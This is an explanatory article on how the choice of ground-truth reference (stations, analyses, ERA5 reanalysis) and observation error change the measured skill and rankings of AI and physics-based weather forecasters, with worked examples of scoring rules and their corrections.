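# How the Choice of Ground-Truth Source Changes the Scored Skill of AI Forecasters

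## Forecasts, references and skill scores

Forecast verification scores forecasts against a record of what then happened, so the result depends on the record as well as on the forecasts. In October 2026 two research groups found that changing only the record can reverse the ranking of AI and physics-based weather models (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 2026; Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, *Beyond the record*, 2026).

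A reference is the data set against which an evaluator scores a forecast. Weather services call it verification data and machine-learning researchers call it ground truth, but "reference" is more neutral. A reference differs from the truth, which is the quantity itself, such as the actual air temperature over a town at noon. Nobody knows the truth exactly, and every reference contains some error. A resolution source is a reference named in advance. For example, the question "Will it reach 35 °C in Madrid on 1 August?" would come with a named publication whose figure decides the answer. If that publication gives 34.9 °C, the answer is no, even if the air actually reached 35 °C.

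### Two kinds of AI forecaster

An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next. It takes in temperature, wind, pressure and humidity across the globe, predicts the same quantities a few hours later, and uses that prediction as the starting point for the next step. Huawei's Pangu-Weather has four versions with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, so a 31-hour forecast consists of a 24-hour step, a 6-hour step and a 1-hour step. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues describe this method in *WeatherBench 2* (2023), the paper behind a public benchmark for these models. The lead time is the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes.

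AI models are usually compared with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which computes future weather from the equations of fluid flow and heat. Most studies use its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, which has a grid spacing of about 9 km. ECMWF made HRES identical to the unperturbed "control" run of its ensemble, then removed the duplicate in an upgrade on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The former HRES data stream is now called ENS control, but research papers still use the name HRES.

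A single forecast gives one value for each place and time, while an ensemble gives many because the forecasting centre runs the model repeatedly with small changes. The spread of these runs, called members, expresses the uncertainty. The IFS ensemble has 50 perturbed members plus a control. Google's current AI system has 64 members and forecasts 15 days ahead. It produces its members by injecting random noise into the model (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*). If 16 of the 64 members put a town above 35 °C, the forecast probability of exceeding that temperature is 25%.

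Language models, the systems behind chatbots, make the other kind of AI forecast. An evaluator gives the model a written yes-or-no question with a deadline, and the model returns a probability that the answer is yes. The question may concern the weather, an election or next month's inflation figure. A resolution source supplies the outcome, a single yes or no. Unlike a weather model, the language model does not represent the atmosphere on a grid. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, use questions of the same form.

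### How a station reading, an analysis and a reanalysis come about

The simplest weather reference is a thermometer. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather, sets the international standards in its *Guide to Instruments and Methods of Observation* (2024). The thermometer sits in a ventilated screen between 1.25 and 2 metres above grass, away from buildings and paving, so that it measures the air temperature at that spot and not the heat from sunlight or a warm wall.

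Weather observations cover the world unevenly. WeatherNext 3 used roughly 5,000 airport stations, about 15,000 stations from denser regional networks (as of 2024), and ship and buoy reports that averaged around 3,000 an hour. The regional networks are mostly in Europe and North America. Readings were so sparse in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas that the model's predictions there became strongly biased, so its developers added 2,000 artificial stations an hour, with values taken from gridded data. An evaluator who simply averages errors over all available land stations therefore mostly measures forecast skill in Europe and North America.

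An analysis is a gridded estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment. A weather centre makes it by blending the latest observations with a short forecast from the previous analysis (ECMWF, *Earth system data assimilation*, 2020). ECMWF's *Assimilation methods* describes the blend as a weighted average, with weights that depend on the typical error of each ingredient. Suppose the short forecast for a grid point is 20 °C with a typical error of 1 °C, and a thermometer there reads 21 °C with a typical error of 0.5 °C. If the errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so the forecast gets one fifth of the weight, the thermometer gets four fifths, and the analysis is 20.8 °C. Where there are no instruments nearby, the forecast gets a much larger share, because the model has to carry information in from elsewhere.

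Real systems do this for all variables at once. ECMWF's system takes in around 800 million observations a day, according to ECMWF's introduction to the subject, *Reanalysis* (2026).

Weather centres keep improving their models, so an archive of old analyses mixes changes in the weather with changes in the software. ECMWF, for example, updates the IFS about once or twice a year. A reanalysis removes that problem by remaking the analyses for past decades with one fixed system. ERA5, ECMWF's fifth-generation reanalysis, uses a version of the IFS from 2016 and gives hourly values from 1940 onwards on a grid of about 31 km. It blends observations in 12-hour windows, so its midnight value draws on measurements taken up to nine hours after midnight, while an operational analysis can wait for only about three hours of later measurements.

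ERA5 is an estimate. When the windstorm Egon crossed the Channel in January 2017, the strongest observed gust was 40.6 metres per second. ERA5 gives 32.7, while an early production run of its successor, ERA6, which has a 14 km grid, gives 38.7 (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*). A forecast of 39 would look much too strong against ERA5 but nearly right against ERA6 or the instrument.

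Another common reference is HRES-fc0, the zero-hour field of the HRES forecast. This is the atmospheric state from which the forecast starts. It differs slightly from ECMWF's official analysis because the official analysis includes an extra step that blends in surface observations.

### Why ERA5 became both training data and yardstick

An AI weather model needs a very large number of training examples in one format, with no gaps. ERA5 provided these for free, and according to ECMWF's introduction to reanalysis, most current models were trained on it, including the centre's own Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists the training data of ten AI weather models, and ERA5 is the primary source for all ten.

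Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues adopted ERA5 as the ground truth for WeatherBench 2 because it covers every place and hour. They cautioned that, although it represents large-scale pressure, wind and upper-air temperature well, it represents surface variables less well and rainfall so badly that they called their own rainfall scores a placeholder. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, required the AI part of every entry to be trained only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014. For consistency, it also scored every entry against ERA5, while acknowledging the dataset's known flaws.

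Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) criticize this arrangement in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, saying that training and evaluation data both lack diversity and that benchmarks should include actual observations. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that it is unfair because AI models are trained almost entirely to reproduce this particular estimate of the atmosphere, while physics-based models were not designed to do so.

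Newer systems depend less on analyses but still use them. WeatherNext 3 learns from station readings and satellite images as well as analyses, and its developers held back 5% of the land stations from training to use for testing. But version 2 of the AIFS ensemble, which ECMWF introduced in 2026, used no observations in training, and it starts each forecast from the IFS's initial state.

### Scores

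For single forecasts the standard score is the mean squared error. With n forecasts x₁ … xₙ and the matching reference values y₁ … yₙ, it is

MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower mean squared error (MSE) is better, and for temperature its unit is K². Because errors are squared, an error of 2 K counts four times as much as an error of 1 K, and the forecast with the lowest expected MSE is the average of the possible outcomes. Studies often report the square root (RMSE), which is in kelvin. For global averages, they weight each grid point by area because latitude-longitude grid boxes shrink towards the poles.

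For the probability p of a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference from the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no.

An ensemble predicts a whole range of values, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares that range with the one value that occurred. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z. Then

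CRPS = ∫ [F(z) − 1{y ≤ z}]² dz

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 when the reference value y is at most z and 0 otherwise. In effect the formula adds up a Brier score for every possible threshold. Take an ensemble of three equally likely values, 19, 20 and 22 °C, and a reference value of 21 °C. Between 19 and 20 the forecast probability is off by a third, between 20 and 21 by two thirds, between 21 and 22 by a third again. The squares add up to 0.67 K. For a single forecast the CRPS is just the absolute error, so a lone forecast of 20 °C would score 1 K. Evaluators usually add a correction for the number of members, so that they can compare a 32-member ensemble with a 64-member one.

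The Brier score and the CRPS are both proper, which means that the best expected score goes to the forecast that matches the real probabilities. The Brier score shows why in one line. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the same for every forecaster. The other term is zero only when p = q, so forecasting above or below q makes the expected score worse.

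The outcome in the formula comes from the reference, so q is the probability that the reference will show the event, which may differ from the probability that the event takes place. If a thermometer reads half a degree too warm, the forecast with the best expected score is also half a degree too warm. A proper scoring rule discourages hedging but does not correct for errors in the reference.

### Skill

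A mean squared error of 1.0 K² means little alone, since some places and seasons are harder than others. A skill score compares the forecaster's mean score S with that of a baseline on the same cases:

skill = 1 − S / S_baseline

A skill score of 0 means the forecaster is no better than the baseline, 1 means it is perfect, and a negative value means it is worse than the baseline. If an AI model has a mean squared error of 1.0 K² and the physics-based baseline has 1.25 K², the model's skill is 1 − 1.0/1.25 = 0.20, or 20%. Using their root mean squared errors, 1.0 and 1.12 K, gives about 11%, so a skill figure should be reported with the error measure used.

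The baseline can be another model or climatology, which is the normal weather for the date. Van Velthoven and colleagues had to use the IFS ensemble as the baseline in their study of record-breaking weather, because a climatology built from past weather gives any new record a probability of zero.

With mean squared error, and with bᵢ for the baseline's forecasts, the formula is

skill = 1 − Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (bᵢ − yᵢ)²

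The reference value yᵢ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Changing the reference therefore changes both sums, and usually by different amounts. One case is enough to see a ranking turn over. The AI model forecasts 20 °C, the physics-based model 21 °C. If the reference is 20.4 °C, the AI model is closer and wins. If another reference has 20.6 °C for the same place and hour, the physics-based model wins. Over many thousands of cases, differences like this largely cancel if they are random. They do not cancel if one reference is systematically cooler, say, over mountains. (A baseline that always answers 50% is a rare exception to the double dependence: its Brier score is 0.25 whatever the outcome.)

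WeatherBench 2 can use a different ground truth for each of the two errors in a skill score. It scores AI models that start from ERA5 against ERA5, and the IFS against HRES-fc0, because the IFS would already show an error at hour zero if it were scored against ERA5. A percentage gain over HRES on that scorecard is therefore based on a ratio of errors measured against two different estimates of the weather.

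A reference can distort a score in four ways. Its values may contain observation error, so even a forecast of the exact truth would get an imperfect score. It may be accurate but describe something different from the forecast. For example, a thermometer measures one spot, while a model's value represents a grid box that can be 30 km across, and the difference is called representativeness error. The reference may depend on the same model or data as one of the forecasters, so the score misses the errors they share. Providers may also publish different values for the same place and hour, which can change the answer to a question about whether a threshold was crossed.

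## Observation error: what a noisy reference does to a score

A verification guide hosted by CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, lists several sources of error in a reference: random and systematic measurement errors, sampling error, and errors from adjusting observations to match the scale of a forecast. Even purely random error, the easiest kind to analyse, can reverse a ranking.

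Write x for the truth and y for the reference value, so that

y = x + e

where e is the observation error. Assume for now that e has a mean of zero and a variance of ω², and that it is independent of both the truth and the forecast. A thermometer with a typical error of 0.7 K has ω² of about 0.5 K².

### Squared error

For a forecast f, the expected squared error against the reference is

E(f − y)² = E(f − x)² − 2E[(f − x)e] + E(e²) = E(f − x)² + ω²

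The middle term vanishes because e averages zero whatever the forecast's own error is. The noise therefore adds the same ω² to every forecaster's mean squared error and does not change their expected order.

The skill score does change. Take again an AI model with a mean squared error of 1.0 K² and a physics-based baseline with 1.25 K², which gives a skill of 20%. With ω² = 0.5 K² the errors become 1.5 and 1.75 K², and the skill is 1 − 1.5/1.75, or 14%. In general

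measured skill = true skill × S_baseline / (S_baseline + ω²)

so the loss is largest where the baseline's own error is small. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, point out that observation error therefore matters most at short lead times. Suppose an AI model is truly 20% better than its baseline at every lead time. If the baseline's error is 0.5 K² at one day and 10 K² at ten days, the measured skill is 10% at one day and 19% at ten. A plot of skill against lead time would show the AI model pulling ahead, although its real advantage never changed.

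Observation error also affects comparisons of scores over time. If a weather service replaces its old thermometers with better ones, every forecaster's score improves that year. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, warned that changes in observation quality can mask real changes in forecast performance.

For squared error, an evaluator can correct for this by subtracting ω² from each mean squared error before taking the ratio, which brings the 14% back to 20%. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of ω². In this example, assuming 0.2 K² would give a skill of 16%, and assuming 0.8 K² would give 26%.

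The order of forecasters is guaranteed to hold only while the assumptions about e hold. Suppose the thermometer also reads 0.5 K too warm on average, the baseline runs 0.5 K too warm, and the AI model has no bias. The extra terms then add 0.25 K² to the AI model's error and subtract 0.25 K² from the baseline's. This reverses their order, with 1.25 K² for the AI model and 1.0 K² for the baseline (plus ω² for both). Random errors in the reference can also change the order if a forecast shares them, as it may when one modelling system produces both the forecast and the reference.

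### Testing whether a difference is real

In a finite sample the noise cancels only approximately. Let d be the amount by which the baseline's squared error exceeds the AI model's in one case, and b the baseline's forecast. Then

d against the reference = d against the truth − 2e(b − f)

The added term averages zero but has variance 4ω²E(b − f)², so it adds more noise to d the further apart the two forecasts are.

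This matters for the Diebold–Mariano test, the usual check on whether one forecaster is better than another. The test divides the mean of d by its standard error, and a ratio beyond about 1.96 in either direction counts as significant at the 5% level. Suppose the AI model and the baseline have Gaussian errors with the variances above, their forecasts typically differ by 1 K, and there are 300 independent cases. Against the truth, d has a mean of 0.25 K² and a variance of about 3.6 K⁴, which gives a ratio of 2.3. Observation error with ω² = 0.5 K² adds another 2 K⁴ to the variance, and the ratio falls to 1.8. The average advantage is the same but the test no longer detects it. (Real weather cases are not independent, since one hot day tends to follow another, so a real evaluation needs many more than 300.)

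Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, proved that tests of equal predictive ability gain power as the reference becomes more precise. Their example is economic growth, which nobody can measure exactly and for which statistical offices keep revising their estimates. They scored professional forecasts of US growth against three estimates, one built from spending, one from incomes and one that combines the two. As expected, forecasts made one quarter ahead beat those made two or four quarters ahead, and the evidence for this was stronger when the estimate of growth was more precise.

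When the reference is noisy but right on average, only one family of error measures, the Bregman losses, leaves the expected difference between two forecasters' scores unchanged. Every Bregman loss, including squared error, has its lowest expected value when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Absolute error is not a Bregman loss, because its expected value is lowest when the forecast is the median.

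Even when a reference's errors average zero, they can make a perfect forecaster score worse than a biased one on absolute error. For example, a thermometer might read 0.2 K too low in five cases out of six and 1 K too high in the sixth, when sunlight reaches the sensor. Against this thermometer, a forecaster who always gives the exact truth has a mean absolute error of 0.33 K, while one who is always 0.2 K too low has 0.20 K. With squared error the perfect forecaster scores better, by 0.20 to 0.24 K², and the gap of 0.04 K² is exactly the other forecaster's true squared error. More data would not fix the ranking under absolute error. In Hoga and Dimitriadis's simulations, the distortions from such measures grew with the sample size. They advise extreme caution about published comparisons that use absolute error for inflation or growth.

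### Ensembles

Candille and Talagrand (2008), in *Impact of observational error on the validation of ensemble prediction systems*, note that evaluators usually check ensembles as if the observations were exact. This assumption distorts the spread-skill ratio, which divides the typical spread of the members by the root mean squared error of their average and equals 1 for a well-calibrated ensemble. Suppose a well-calibrated ensemble has a spread of 1 K and its average has an error variance of 1 K². Against a reference with error variance ω² = 0.5 K², the measured error variance is 1.5 K² and the ratio drops to 1/√1.5, or 0.82, which makes the ensemble look overconfident. Bessac and Naveau get the same ratio with a perfect forecast of variance 2 and corrupted observations of variance 3.

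It is hard to tell from the ratio alone how much of a shortfall is real. For near-surface temperature in 2022, Wessel and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 for the IFS ensemble at short lead times and about 0.88 at five days. A constant observation error would make the ratio rise like this even for a perfect ensemble, because it matters less as forecast errors grow. But observation error is unlikely to be the main explanation here, because the reference temperature was above all the ensemble members far more often than it was below them all, and symmetric noise would put it outside the ensemble about equally often on each side.

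Observation error also affects the CRPS. Suppose the truth has a Gaussian distribution around the ensemble mean with a variance of 1 K². Scored against the truth, the correct forecast distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.564 K, and one that is too wide, with a variance of 1.5 K², has 0.571 K. Scored against a reference with error variance ω² = 0.5 K², they have 0.697 K and 0.691 K, so the too-wide forecast scores better. The difference is only about 1%, but many published comparisons between good models rely on differences not much larger.

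One remedy is to widen each forecast distribution by the known error of the reference and then compute the CRPS as usual. In the example this gives 0.691 K for the correct forecast and 0.695 K for the one that is too wide, so the correct forecast scores better again. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, arrived at this method while repairing an earlier one that spread out the observation instead of the forecast. They showed that the earlier method was improper because it gave the best expected score to a forecaster who overstated the uncertainty by exactly the distribution of the observation error.

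Widening the forecast still leaves the noise in the score. The correct forecast has a CRPS of 0.564 K against the truth, but once widened it scores 0.691 K against the noisy observations, and an evaluator with a better thermometer would get something in between. A Met Office talk at an ECMWF verification workshop (2007) objected that adding noise to the forecast treats the observation's error as a fault of the forecast. That is reasonable if the forecast cannot represent small-scale detail at the site. Whether the noise is added to the forecast or the observation makes no difference to a histogram of where the observation falls among the ensemble members, but it matters for yes-or-no events.

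### Yes-or-no events

With yes-or-no events even random noise is no longer harmless on average. Let x be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and y be what the reference records. Two error rates describe the reference:

r0 = Pr(y = 1 | x = 0), the rate of false positives

r1 = Pr(y = 0 | x = 1), the rate of false negatives

The reference can err only downward when the event happened and only upward when it did not. The error therefore depends on the truth, so the middle term in the squared-error formula no longer vanishes. Although the Brier score is a squared error, the safe result for squared error does not carry over to it.

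Even an unbiased instrument often records a rare event falsely more times than it misses one. Suppose temperatures vary around normal with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the event is a temperature more than 2 units above normal. The event happens 2.3% of the time, but a thermometer whose random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 units records it 3.7% of the time, because many more true temperatures lie just below the threshold than just above it.

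If the event has probability q, the reference records it with probability

q′ = q(1 − r1) + (1 − q)r0

and since the Brier score is proper, q′ is the report with the best expected score. Take an event with a true probability of 2%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20%. Then q′ = 0.016 + 0.049 = 0.065. Three quarters of the recorded events never happened. Consider a forecaster who says 2%, which is right, and another who says 8%. Against the truth their expected Brier scores are 0.0196 and 0.0232. Against this reference they are 0.0628 and 0.0610, and the one who overstated the risk fourfold comes out ahead.

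Lopsided error rates are not even necessary for this. Suppose the reference gets the answer wrong at the same rate ε in both directions, as might happen when a person settles forecasting questions and makes an occasional mistake. Let d now stand for the distance between the forecast probability and the true outcome, so that 90% on something that happened has d = 0.1. With probability ε the reference shows the opposite outcome and the distance becomes 1 − d. The expected Brier score is

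(1 − ε)d² + ε(1 − d)² = d² + ε(1 − 2d)

If the reference records the wrong outcome with probability ε, a forecast at distance d from the true outcome has an expected Brier loss that is higher by ε(1 − 2d). The error adds nothing to the loss of a 50% forecast, adds almost the full ε to that of a confident correct forecast, and lowers that of a confident wrong one.

A reference that records the wrong outcome for 5% of questions (ε = 0.05) can reverse a ranking. Suppose forecaster A always gives 70% to the outcome that occurs, while forecaster B gives it 95% in nine questions out of ten and 10% in the tenth. B has the better true Brier score, 0.083 against 0.090, but the worse expected score under this reference, 0.120 against 0.110. B loses more from the errors because each one that falls on a question where B gave 95% to the true outcome adds 0.9 to B's score for that question.

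### Ferro's correction

Ferro's answer was a new class of scores that give, on average, the value the ordinary score would have had against the truth. For the Brier score the construction is short. Because x is either 0 or 1, x² equals x, and

(f − x)² = f² + x(1 − 2f)

The right-hand side contains x only once and not squared. So any quantity whose average equals x can stand in for it, and one such quantity is

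x̂ = (y − r0) / (1 − r0 − r1)

If the event did not happen, y averages r0 and x̂ averages 0. If it did happen, y averages 1 − r1 and x̂ averages 1. Putting x̂ in place of x gives the error-corrected Brier score, which Wessel and colleagues write in the equivalent form

(f − y)² + r_y [(f − y)² − (f − 1 + y)²] / (1 − r0 − r1)

where r_y is r0 if the reference shows no event and r1 if it shows one.

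With the error rates above, r0 = 0.05 and r1 = 0.2, a forecast of 30% gets a corrected score of 0.063 if the reference shows no event and 0.597 if it shows one. When the event did not happen, the reference is right 95% of the time, so the average corrected score is 0.95 × 0.063 + 0.05 × 0.597 = 0.09, which is 0.3², the Brier score against the truth. When the event did happen, the average is 0.2 × 0.063 + 0.8 × 0.597 = 0.49, which is also the Brier score against the truth, 0.7². For the forecasters who said 2% and 8%, the correction restores the scores of 0.0196 and 0.0232 and therefore their correct order.

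A single corrected score can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of an ordinary Brier score. For example, a forecast of 10% scores −0.043 when no event is recorded and 1.02 when one is. Corrected scores are meaningful only when averaged over many cases.

The correction also needs accurate error rates, and for rare events it is very sensitive to the false-positive rate, r0. In the example, the reference records the event 6.5% of the time. With the true r0 of 5%, a forecast of 2% has the best expected score. An error of one percentage point in r0 changes the best forecast by more than half, to 3.3% if the evaluator assumes 4% and to 0.7% if the evaluator assumes 6%.

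Pocernich, in *Incorporating measurement error in skill assessment*, shows this sensitivity in aircraft-icing forecasts checked against pilots' reports. Their skill score was 0.342 if the reports contained no misclassification and 0.227 if the misclassification rate was 0.1. The data alone cannot show which score is right, so the method in *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* takes the error rates from "gold standard" data or expert opinion. Pocernich also notes a sampling problem that these rates do not capture. Pilots report only from where they fly, and people miss some tornadoes, so the cases available for evaluation are not a fair sample of the forecasts.

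The method also breaks down as r0 + r1 approaches 1. When the sum equals 1, the reference shows the event equally often whether or not it happened, so it gives no information about the truth, and the formula divides by zero. Just below 1, the corrected scores are still right on average but vary widely. With r0 = 0.05 and r1 = 0.9, the forecast of 30% scores −0.31 when the reference shows no event and 7.69 when it shows one. The variance is 400 times that of the ordinary Brier score, so an evaluator would need about 400 times as many cases for the same precision. Wessel and colleagues treat any result with 1 − r0 − r1 below 0.05 as diagnostic only.

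For numerical quantities, Ferro corrected the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which judges a forecast by its mean and variance. With Gaussian noise, the closely related logarithmic score can be corrected by subtracting ω² from the squared distance between the reference and the forecast mean, as in the correction for mean squared error.

### Averaging over the possible truths

Bessac and Naveau approach the problem from the other side. Ferro asks what score, averaged over the possible readings, would match the score against a given truth. They start with the reading and average the ordinary score over all the truths that could have produced it:

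s(F, y) = E[s₀(F, X) | Y = y]

Here F is the forecast, s₀ is the ordinary score, X is the unknown truth and Y is the reference value. To compute this, the evaluator needs the distribution of the observation error and a prior distribution for the truth, for which they use climatology.

Suppose temperatures at a station average 20 °C with a variance of 4 K², the thermometer has an error variance of 1 K², and it reads 25 °C. If both distributions are Gaussian, the truth given this reading has a mean of 24 °C, four fifths of the way from the average to the reading, and a variance of 0.8 K². A forecast of 23 °C has a squared error of 4 K² against the reading. Subtracting the noise variance gives 3 K². Bessac and Naveau's method gives (24 − 23)² + 0.8 = 1.8 K², which is lower because a reading so far above average is probably a little too high.

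In *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, Naveau and Bessac (2018) proved that, for any given forecast distribution, their score has the same mean as Ferro's and a variance that is never larger, so its advantage is less variation from case to case. In later simulations with 1,000 observations at a time, Bessac and Naveau tested how well different scores distinguish a perfect forecast from an imperfect one. With the ordinary score against noisy observations, the test rejected the perfect forecast too often, and this got worse as the noise grew. Their own score did about as well as a score computed against the truth. They also tried their score on hourly wind speeds at a Wisconsin station in January 2012, assuming a measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its averages were closer to the ideal values than those of the ordinary score and varied much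 less. They also derived a version for quantities such as rainfall, where errors grow with the amount.

The equality of means holds for one fixed forecast distribution while the truth varies, as in the simulations, but it can fail for weather forecasts that change every day. A real forecast goes up when the truth goes up, so it carries information about the truth that the reading and the climatology lack. A forecaster who gives the exact temperature every day at the station above has a true mean squared error of 0, and Ferro's corrected value is also 0 on average, but Bessac and Naveau's score with a climatological starting point averages 1.6 K². The same score gives the correct value, 4 K², for a forecaster who always says 20 °C, so it understates the skilful forecaster's lead. An evaluator could start from a distribution that takes the forecast into account, but would then have to assume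 the forecast's skill before measuring it.

### Error rates that depend on the forecast

Ferro's correction assumes that the reference makes mistakes at the same rate whatever the forecast was. This is rarely true for events defined by a threshold on a continuous quantity, such as "above 35 °C". After a forecast of 50%, the temperature is usually close to the threshold, so a small measurement error can flip the recorded outcome. Such errors almost never matter after a forecast of 1%, because the temperature is usually far below the threshold.

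The correction can go badly wrong with one pooled rate. Suppose the pooled false-positive rate is 5%, but the actual rate is 0.1% for cases with a forecast of 1%. If the event never happens in those cases, their corrected Brier score averages about −0.064, although a true Brier score cannot be negative. Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Uncertainties in the observational reference* by letting r0 and r1 vary with the forecast probability. Wessel and colleagues, who applied the method to the heat records of 2022, estimated the rates in ten bins of forecast probability for each month.

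Ramon and colleagues studied seasonal forecasts, which give the chance of, for example, a windier winter than usual some months ahead. Seasonal forecasters commonly check these against a reanalysis as if it had no errors, but the errors for wind speed and rainfall are substantial. For the doctoral thesis behind this work, *High-quality observations for improved seasonal predictions*, Ramon Gamon (2022) collected wind records from 222 tall towers around the world and compared five global reanalyses with them. The Brier score of a seasonal wind forecast depended strongly on which reference he used, enough to affect which of several prediction systems an evaluator would choose as best. He compared two published remedies and recommended the error-corrected scores. Ramon and colleagues then showed that the true skill can be approximated whichever reference the evaluator starts from, and they warned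 against picking a reference arbitrarily. They also found it helpful to use an ensemble reanalysis, whose several plausible versions of the past give some idea of its uncertainty.

The extended score is still right on average, but it is no longer proper, because forecasters can change the error rates used in the correction by changing their forecasts. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% for forecasts below 10% and 10% for forecasts from 10% to 20%, with a false-negative rate of 20% throughout. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% can expect a corrected score of 0.048 by reporting 5%. Reporting 10% improves the expected score to −0.048, because the evaluator then assumes that more of the recorded events are false. People could exploit this in a contest with published rates, but a weather model trained before anyone estimated the rates could not. The evaluator could remove the gain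 by re-estimating the rates from that forecaster's own reports, but would need the true outcomes to compare them with.

### Where the error rates come from

All of these corrections need r0 and r1, or ω², which describe how the reference differs from the truth, and nobody has the truth. In practice, an evaluator estimates them by comparing the reference with a second data set and treating that one as the truth, so the corrected score estimates the score against the second data set.

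The corrected score exactly equals the ordinary Brier score against the second data set if the evaluator estimates r0 and r1 from the same cases that are being scored, separately for each forecast probability. The average of x̂ within each group then equals the group's share of events in the second data set, so the correction adds nothing over using that data set directly. Any difference between the two scores comes from pooling, for instance from giving forecasts of 0.1% and 9% the same error rates.

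The correction is more useful when the better data are scarce. Research-grade instruments at a few dozen sites can supply error rates for thousands of ordinary stations, if the ordinary stations have the same errors elsewhere. Researchers can check that assumption at some sites, but it is weakest in places with few instruments of any kind.

If neither data set is clearly better, an evaluator can swap their roles and see whether the ranking survives. Wessel and colleagues did this with ERA5 and HRES-fc0. It is a fair test of whether the conclusion depends on which of the two is closer to the truth, but it cannot reveal errors that both contain. For two references with error variances ω₁² and ω₂², the variance of their difference is

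ω₁² + ω₂² − 2 cov(e₁, e₂)

so it equals the sum of the error variances only when the errors are unrelated. ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both come from versions of the IFS and take in many of the same observations, so their errors are probably positively correlated. The disagreement between them then understates how far the two are from the truth.

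## Station representativeness: a point measurement and a grid-box forecast

Even a flawless thermometer would disagree with a flawless weather model, because it measures one spot and not the average over a grid box. Write X for the true temperature at the thermometer, X̄ for the true average over the box, y for the reading and f for the forecast. Then

y − f = (y − X) + (X − X̄) + (X̄ − f)

The first bracket is the instrument error, the middle one is the representativeness error, and the last is the forecast error. Neither a better thermometer nor a better forecast for the grid box reduces the representativeness error.

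Representativeness error is often large. Ben Bouallègue (2020), a scientist at ECMWF, calls it the main source of observation uncertainty for surface variables. In *Machine Learning in NWP*, his colleague Magnusson (2025) labels the sources of ECMWF's summer temperature errors at European stations. He attributes the error at the shortest lead times to biases and representativeness, with short-range forecast error in brackets, and the later growth to loss of predictability.

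### A fixed part and a varying part

Some of the mismatch is the same every day, because a station always stands in the same valley or on the same coast. Elevation is the simplest case. Air cools by about 6.5 K per kilometre of height on average, so a station 300 m below the mean height of its grid box is about 1.95 K warmer than the box. If neither model corrects for this, the mismatch adds (1.95 K)², or about 3.8 K², to both mean squared errors. In the earlier examples, the AI model's error would rise from 1.0 to 4.8 K² and the baseline's from 1.25 to 5.05 K², so the skill would fall from 20% to about 5%.

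The AI model stays ahead here only because neither model has a bias of its own. As with the thermometer that reads too warm, a baseline whose mean squared error of 1.25 K² included a warm bias of 0.5 K would score better than the AI model, at 3.1 K² against 4.8 K².

Such offsets don't largely cancel over a network, because people build weather stations where they live and work, and these places tend to be lower than the grid box's elevation. *Evaluation of forecasts by a global data-driven weather model* (Bremnes, Nipen and Seierstad, 2024) used 183 Norwegian stations, most of them along the coast, in fjords and in valleys. ECMWF's temperature forecasts were too cold at these stations on average, possibly because of elevation differences and a cold bias along the coast in winter.

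Near coasts, the mismatch between a station reading and a grid-box value changes with the time of day. On 26 July 2023 the station on the Greek island of Skyros recorded 44.0 °C, while the highest ERA5 value for the same place was 31.6 °C. Jin, Weyn and colleagues (2024) found in *WeatherReal*, a Microsoft benchmark built from station readings, that ERA5's daily temperature range there mostly stayed within 3 °C, while the station's often exceeded 10 °C. They attribute this to the region's many islands and the nearby sea, which warms and cools much more slowly than land. Adding a fixed correction to every forecast for Skyros would not help much, because the gap is widest on hot afternoons.

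The rest of the mismatch varies with the weather. A shower can soak one side of a town and miss the other, and a gust can hit the mast but not the field next to it. These differences average roughly zero over many days, but their squares do not, so they affect a score much like the random observation error ω² of the previous section.

Forecasts and station measurements also differ in timing, because most AI models give values every six hours. In India, the daytime values fall at 11:30 and 17:30, before and after the hottest part of the afternoon. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, report that the six-hourly forecasts of ECMWF's AIFS were 5 K below the observed maximum temperature during the Delhi heatwave of May 2022.

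### What a perfect model would score at a rain gauge

Rain varies so much over short distances that the mismatch between a gauge reading and a grid-box average can dominate the score. Zsoter, Göber and Richardson (2007), in *Could a perfect model ever satisfy the forecaster*, note that a physics-based model has to forecast area averages because it must conserve water. But forecasters tend to read its output as local predictions and check it against rain gauges. Zsoter and colleagues think this has led people to underrate numerical rain forecasts.

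Workshop slides by Zsoter and colleagues describe two reactions to a forecast of 20 mm. One forecaster concludes that there is some risk of even 50 mm. Another finds 50 mm in the gauge at "Stratford upon Point" and declares the model wrong. To show how little the second reaction proves, Zsoter and colleagues imagine a perfect model that forecasts the average of the gauges in each grid box. When people read box values as local forecasts, no model on that grid can score better against the individual gauges than this one. The 2008 journal version, with Göber as first author, calls a person who reads box values this way a naive forecaster.

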